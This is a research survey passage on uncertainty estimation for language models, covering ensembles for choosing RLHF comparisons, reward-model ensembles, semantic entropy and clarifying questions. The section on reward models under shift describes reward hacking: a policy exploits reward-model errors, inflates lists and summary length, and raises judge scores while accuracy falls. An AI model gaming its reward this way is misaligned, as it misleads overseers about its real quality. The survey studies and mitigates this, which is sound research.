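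Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, generated 100 responses to each prompt with Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and tested four ways to choose two of them:

- Passive exploration picks the pair at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses that a single reward model scores highly.
- Infomax picks the pair for which an ensemble's predicted preferences vary most.
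- Double Thompson sampling applies Thompson sampling twice, with a new random ensemble member for each response.

The ensemble consisted of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's frozen features. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 passive comparisons with about a tenth as many. It clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the best method without uncertainty estimates. Infomax did well at first but fell behind, perhaps because it kept selecting responses already known to be poor.

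The single reward model and the ensemble had similar NLL on individual comparisons, but the ensemble had a much better joint loss. In the Neural Testbed, too, scores on single predictions did not reveal the difference between methods.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They added 100 small networks, each paired with a fixed random part like the epinet's, which increased the parameter count by less than 5%. Their system used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard RLHF with 200,000.

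Uncertainty estimates account for only part of this gain. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the original language model, while the new method updated the language and reward models after every 64 comparisons. The new method also added a small constant to the training signal, which prevented a collapse in performance. A version with both changes but no uncertainty estimates beat the standard method by a wide margin, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved it further. The paper's thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. Both studies used a larger reward model in place of human raters, and both come from the group that developed epinets.

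*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested a method that first picks prompts by the entropy of one model's responses, then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long, though it did prevent some collapses in general ability in one small model. This is weak evidence against ensembles, because the method doesn't estimate what the model would learn from a comparison and favours pairs for which the model already has a clear preference.

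According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that ensemble-based active learning for reward models did no better than random selection, and that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. However, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains over existing methods from a new way of selecting uncertain pairs. Whether uncertainty estimates improve selection evidently depends heavily on the method.

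### Reward models under shift

RLHF also creates dataset shift. As training changes the language model, its responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. The language model can then raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters represented the true preferences. They combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here are two invented responses, with the variance multiplied by 0.5:

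| Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean favours the first response because of one very high score, which may be an error. The other two rules favour the second.

When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the training labels were wrong. The two cautious rules avoided overoptimization both with and without these label errors, but averaging the reward models' scores did not prevent it when labels were wrong.

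In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembling still helped with the largest reward models tested (1.3 billion parameters), but this doesn't show how best to use a fixed budget.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and varied the pretraining too. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. These are the results for the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, when the reward models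 chose among summaries of online posts:

| Reward model | Share of summaries better than the original model's |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Separate pretraining also helped in the image ensembles built by Mustafa and colleagues and by Tran and colleagues. The judge here was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it might share some of the smaller models' errors. A language model not trained on those data also rated the ensembles' choices above the single model's, but it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

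Ensemble members still shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. For an assistant trained to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. All the members gave these responses high scores, so measuring their disagreement didn't reveal the problem.

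Using more varied models may not solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models from different families. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the average judgment kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the language model closer to what the biased average rewards.

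Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every reward model overrates long responses by one point. The scores would be exactly the same if long responses really were one point better and the models were right. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answers. They also show how searching through more responses makes the problem worse. If the ensemble's average score has an error variance of v and the errors follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of K responses is overrated on average by at most

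√(2v log K)

leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. With v = 1, this limit is 2.4 points for 16 responses and 3.7 for 1,000.

These ensembles can be built with less compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three final layers did about as well as three full models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian last layer, and found that none was consistently best. The size and initial training of the underlying model mattered most. Methods that use frozen features did much better when the model had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. But the study tested only how well the models predicted preferences, not whether they prevented reward hacking.

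Other researchers change the reward model instead of adding ensemble members. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects for the shift by reweighting the training comparisons to match the current language model's responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards, from which one can derive a rule for handling uncertainty.

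### Signals from a single language model

Someone deciding only whether to trust a language model's answer may not need several models, because the model's own estimate is one signal. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues prompted models for the probability that a proposed answer was true, and trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The trained models' predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there, which is a concern under shift.

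Another signal is agreement among several answers sampled from the same model. A simple count treats different wordings as different answers, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" four times and "Lyon" twice. The entropy is 1.52 bits when each wording counts separately but 0.72 bits when the first two count as one answer.

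If all ten answers were "Lyon", the semantic entropy would be zero. The method can detect errors that vary between samples, but not a mistake the model makes consistently. An ensemble might detect that mistake if another member had learned the right answer. Semantic entropy can also be high when the model doesn't lack knowledge, because some requests, such as naming a prime number, have many correct answers. These signals can therefore help decide when to check an answer, but are less suited to deciding which data to buy.

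### Beyond uncertainty about weights

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, argue that research has focused too narrowly on accuracy with large image and text datasets. They expect Bayesian methods to help with neglected problems such as active learning, continual learning and scientific data, and propose combining these methods with large pretrained models. The RLHF results support part of this case, but the successful systems used small ensembles on top of a large model rather than Bayesian inference over all its weights.

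For language models, some researchers think that uncertainty about weights is too narrow a subject. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce. The experiment might be asking the user a question, looking up a document or adding an example to the prompt. For a question x and a possible clarification C, the reducible part is

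entropy of the answer given x − average entropy of the answer given x and C

BALD uses the same formula, with the model's weights in place of C. Suppose a user asks for the population of Georgia, and every member of an ensemble gives a 50% probability to the country's figure and 50% to the US state's. The BALD score is zero because the members agree completely. But asking which Georgia the user means would remove all of the uncertainty, which is one bit.

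Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Position*, a 2025 paper on language-model agents, that common definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other and lose their meaning in conversation. They propose studying what users leave unspecified, how follow-up questions can help, and how a model can express uncertainty in words as well as numbers. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that most research still tests single questions, while agents act over many steps and their uncertainty changes along the way.

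Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that calibration has improved with scale, but argue that larger models will still need this work because language will stay ambiguous and some subjects will always have little training text. Their own approach is limited because someone has to think of a possible source of uncertainty before measuring it. Language models can suggest clarifications, but a model that had never encountered the country of Georgia would not suggest asking which Georgia the user meant.
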